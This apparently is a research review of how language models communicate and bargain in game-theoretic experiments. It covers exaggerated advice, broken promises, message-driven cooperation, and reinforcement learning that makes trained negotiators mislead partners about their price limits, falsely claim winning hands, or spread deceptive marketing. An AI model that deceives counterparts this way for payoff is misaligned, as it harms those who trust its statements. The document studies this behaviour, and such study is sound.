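| Bias | Intervals in the finest equilibrium | Information, equilibrium | Information, models | Sender's loss, equilibrium | Sender's loss, models |
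|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The messages became only slightly less informative as the bias grew, though Crawford and Sobel predict the direction of the change. The models reported the state plus their bias instead of using intervals, like the ramp car that needs a gap of 0.5 and asks for 0.6. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver learned to subtract the bias, so the exaggeration did not mislead it or benefit the sender. Telling the sender to maximize its own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

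In the theory, this code cannot last, because a sender that expects the correction exaggerates further. The prompted models never did so. They also did better than the equilibrium allows, since a vague message reduces accuracy for the sender too. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, so the models may have learned this tendency along with the language.

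To test whether the models could work out the equilibrium, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. With the hint, the sender's own loss was worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When the researchers gave a number of intervals that no equilibrium can have, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated the true intervals in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, so it may have reproduced a familiar formula for whatever number it got. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have the strategic ability but do not use it unless asked.

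The study nearly reported the opposite of its main result. The original program took the first number in each message as the report, so it read "Interval 7" as the value 7. As a result, it classified a GPT-5.5 sender that was naming seven precise intervals as using two. The researchers found the mistake only by scoring the raw text directly. Other studies that measure honesty through another program could make a similar mistake.

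### Promises that the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested statements about what the sender will do, rather than advice about a fact the sender knows. They gave nine models six well-known games with three to five players, told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, and asked for its real action. In the public goods game, for example, each player has five tokens, and whatever the players put into a common pool grows by half before they share it equally. With three players, each token a player contributes returns half a token to that player. A player who announced a contribution of five tokens but keeps them all is 2.5 tokens better off if the others keep their word.

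The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates hardly changed with the number of players, but depended more on how breaking the announcement affected others. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without harming the group, as when it had announced that it would volunteer but someone else had also volunteered, it did so 73% of the time. When the gain came at the group's expense, it did so 38% of the time.

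A player that cared only about the stated payoff, and expected the others to keep their promises, would have broken its word in both cases. The models therefore kept their word more often than the theory predicts, although in the games with more than two options this was probably due in part to their failing to find the best action. Another language model read 20,428 explanations that the models gave when they broke promises. Most showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was contradicting its announcement.

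The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same temptations. But a model may be less likely to keep a promise that a prompt attributes to it than one it wrote. The result also covers only the sender's side, since no one in the experiment had to decide whether to believe the promise.

### Messages that steady behaviour

Two studies from the same laboratory tested whether a round of free messages makes a model's play more stable. Both used small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in ten-round games whose length the players did not know. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, ran 100 repeated prisoner's dilemmas for each combination of four models and six descriptions of the situation, such as business or international relations. They fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rate in each round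 and measured how far the rates strayed from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a neutral description, one-sentence messages cut this distance from 0.37 to 0.06 for Qwen 2.5. For Falcon 3, which was already fairly steady without messages, it fell only from 0.05 to 0.03, a change within the range of chance.

In the later study, Lorè and colleagues examined 19,200 pairs of players in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (where each player would rather defect if the other cooperates, and cooperate if the other defects) and Harmony (where cooperating is best whatever the other does). They counted how often a player changed its action from one round to the next.

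| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| All models and games | 63.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, prisoner's dilemma | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, Harmony | 99.8% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2, Harmony | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| Falcon 3, Stag Hunt | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Players also settled on cooperation more often and earned between 0.4 and 1.0 points more per round, in games with payoffs from 0 to 5. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five, all of which used social or team descriptions.

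Lorè and Heydari contrast their finding with a theory in which players whose incentives diverge can only babble, but this overstates Crawford and Sobel's result, as Cao and colleagues also did. Crawford and Sobel's model also has little bearing on stability in these games, because neither player has private information. With messages, switching fell by 39 points in the Stag Hunt and by 44 in Harmony. If messages worked by announcing credible intentions, they should have helped in the Stag Hunt, where the players need to coordinate, and done little in Harmony, where a player needs no information about the other. Without messages, Qwen changed its action in every round in 91.5% of cases, even when one action was always better, so most of the effect seems to come from messages breaking this pattern.

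The content of messages still had some effect. In tests with fixed histories, the models' reactions to selfish and cooperative messages depended on what the partner had just done. They took both words and behaviour into account, which is a first step towards judging whether a message is believable. But steadier play is a poor measure of honesty, because a player that promises to cooperate and always defects is also steady.

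### Training a bargainer on its own profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied prompted and trained models in the same game, which makes their study the best available comparison of the two. A buyer and a seller haggle over a product such as a kilogram of rice. The most the buyer will pay is always higher than the least the seller will accept, so any price between the two benefits both. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never trade, both get nothing.

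The buyer and seller both want a deal, but their interests over the price are exactly opposed. A claim about one's own limit is therefore not self-signalling, since every seller would like the buyer to think the goods cost a lot. Five prompted models behaved accordingly when GPT-5.2 scored their honesty about their limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at their own expense). Players that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning they misled without quite lying. Their partners scored between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, meaning they were slightly too trusting.

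Yet the misled players got the better deals. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a buyer without information about the seller's limit took 70% of the gain from the trade, and a seller without the buyer's took 68%. Lacking this information, a player usually opened with a price beyond what the other could accept. The informed player, whose information showed that a deal was possible, gave way. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side should get the better deal, but the prompted models failed to use their information to their advantage.

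The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the game's reward.

1. The program draws 64 bargaining situations, with new limits each time, and plays each one 16 times. The trained model takes one role, and an unchanged copy of the original model takes the other.
2. After each game, the trained model gets a reward equal to its share of the gain. With limits of $1.50 and $2.50 and a price of $1.80, a buyer earns (2.50 − 1.80)/(2.50 − 1.50) = 0.7, and a seller would earn 0.3. Without a deal the reward is 0.
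3. The program ranks the 16 results for the same situation from worst to best. It subtracts the average rank and divides by the spread, so a game counts as good only in comparison with other attempts at the same situation.
4. Training makes the words and prices from the better games more likely and those from the worse games less likely. This method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A variant, CISPO, limits the size of each change more loosely.
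5. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original.

The reward does not depend on honesty, which the judge scored separately. The table compares the model before and after training, in negotiations where the trained side knew both limits and its partner knew only its own.

| Trained role | Method | Price shift in its favour (share of the gain) | Change in its honesty score |
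|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed prices so high that the average buyer paid more than its limit and would have done better not to trade. The two rewards add up to 1 when there is a deal, so the joint payoff is the share of games that end in a deal. It fell by 0.13 with the GRPO seller and by 0.28 with the CISPO seller. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices moved toward the seller instead of settling on an even split. The seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43 depending on the method, and the joint payoff also dropped, for example from 0.90 to 0.83 under CISPO when only the buyer knew both limits.

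It is unclear how much of this is lying. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages, the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, so that advantage depended on what it wrote. The trained seller kept its advantage without messages, though it closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%, so it relied mainly on hard offers. In one published example, the self-trained model wrote the same bland pleasantries as the original model but asked for more extreme prices. Untrained sellers also received slightly lower honesty scores when they faced a trained buyer, although their weights had not changed, so the judge may have counted some tough bargaining as dishonesty. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically, but it could have the same tendency. The researchers also trained only one small model, with its reasoning switched off.

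### What happens along the way

The course of training is clearer in another bargaining study. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on a reward of

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

with 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The untrained buyer opened with an offer close to its budget. Over the first 12 training steps, it learned to open far lower and earned more. Between steps 12 and 20 it asked for so much that many negotiations ended without a deal. After that it learned to argue for its low offers, and its share recovered through step 60. The program would not let the seller go below its cost, so the buyer's persuasion could shift the gain but never trick the seller into a loss. The training seller did not learn either, so nothing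 in the training made it more sceptical.

Bergemann and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between getting a larger share and reaching more deals. They first trained Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which about doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model then restored the number of deals but reduced their share somewhat.

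El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated audiences rather than bargaining partners. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. These audiences could not reply, which makes deception easier than in a negotiation.

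### Honest words, greedy moves

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built a game in which a player's honesty can vary independently of its greed. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both request a number of coins simultaneously. If the requests total more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to what they requested. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round, which exposes any lie.

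Both players do best if they state their hands truthfully and give all ten coins to the player who values them at 10. That player gets 100, and since each player has the winning hand in half the rounds, each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
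|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on their own reward ended up at exactly the greedy result, though some Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing. They still told each other their hands truthfully, but then each asked for all the coins. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the agents signalled but did not listen. A player that always asks for ten coins has no use for the other's message, so lying would have gained nothing, and the models stayed as truthful as their earlier training had made them.

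Piche and colleagues then trained the same kind of agent with the same game and reward, but against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B, that was influenced by its messages. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to outscore its partner. Sometimes it claimed that its losing hand had won, for instance by saying that scissors beat rock, and said that the partner should therefore ask for less. The partner, which was running with little reasoning, accepted this.

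Training agents on the sum of their rewards produces cooperators, but these earned only 17.5 against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment is meant to prevent both greed and this kind of exploitation. It adds a term to the training signal for each move, roughly the partner's gain from the move multiplied by how well the agent has done in recent rounds. If the agent has been doing well, training favours moves that help the partner, and if it has been doing badly, moves that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in response. A new agent trained on its own reward against this fixed player learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer earned it more. Two of eight training runs still ended in greed, and the method failed completely on a different model family. It also requires the partner's gains during training,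 which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

### Habit or incentive

Models in these studies may send truthful messages for at least two reasons. Honesty may be a habit learned from training on human text and then on being helpful, or it may raise their payoff in the game. Prompted models do respond to the payoffs they read, since their exaggeration in the advice game matched the bias almost exactly. But they stopped at one round of exaggeration and did not react to being told to be honest or selfish, which looks more like habit. Trust-and-Split also suggests habit in models that training had given no reason to lie, and shows that the habit can disappear quickly when training does give them a reason.

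Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness gives the sender a higher payoff, and they propose testing this next. A simpler test would add one sentence to the same prompt, stating that the receiver subtracts the sender's bias from any number it gets. Suppose the state is 0.5 and the bias is 0.12. A sender maximizing its payoff would report 0.74 so that the receiver chooses 0.62, the value the sender wants, whereas a sender acting from habit would still report 0.62. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a related design with 18 prompted models. It varies the payoffs, when the model writes its message and the instructions against deception, and records how often the message contradicts the model's choice.

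Prompting a language model cannot show whether its honesty would survive training. Testing this would require training the model on its own payoff in the advice game, at several levels of bias, with a receiver that also learns. Most training so far has kept the other agent fixed. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for instance, the sender learns but the receiver's weights never change, so the receiver cannot learn to distrust the sender.

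Results from small networks suggest that if incentives determine what the model says, its messages will grow coarser as the bias rises, as with Condorelli and Furlan's learners, or keep shifting, as with Calvano and colleagues' sender. If the model's habit is stronger than its incentives, it should go on reporting the state plus its bias however long it trains. At a bias of zero, neither account predicts any loss of honesty, so a decline there would mean that training had damaged the model's use of language in general. Repeating the run with scrambled messages would be a second check, because a sender whose words never reach the receiver has no reason to change them.
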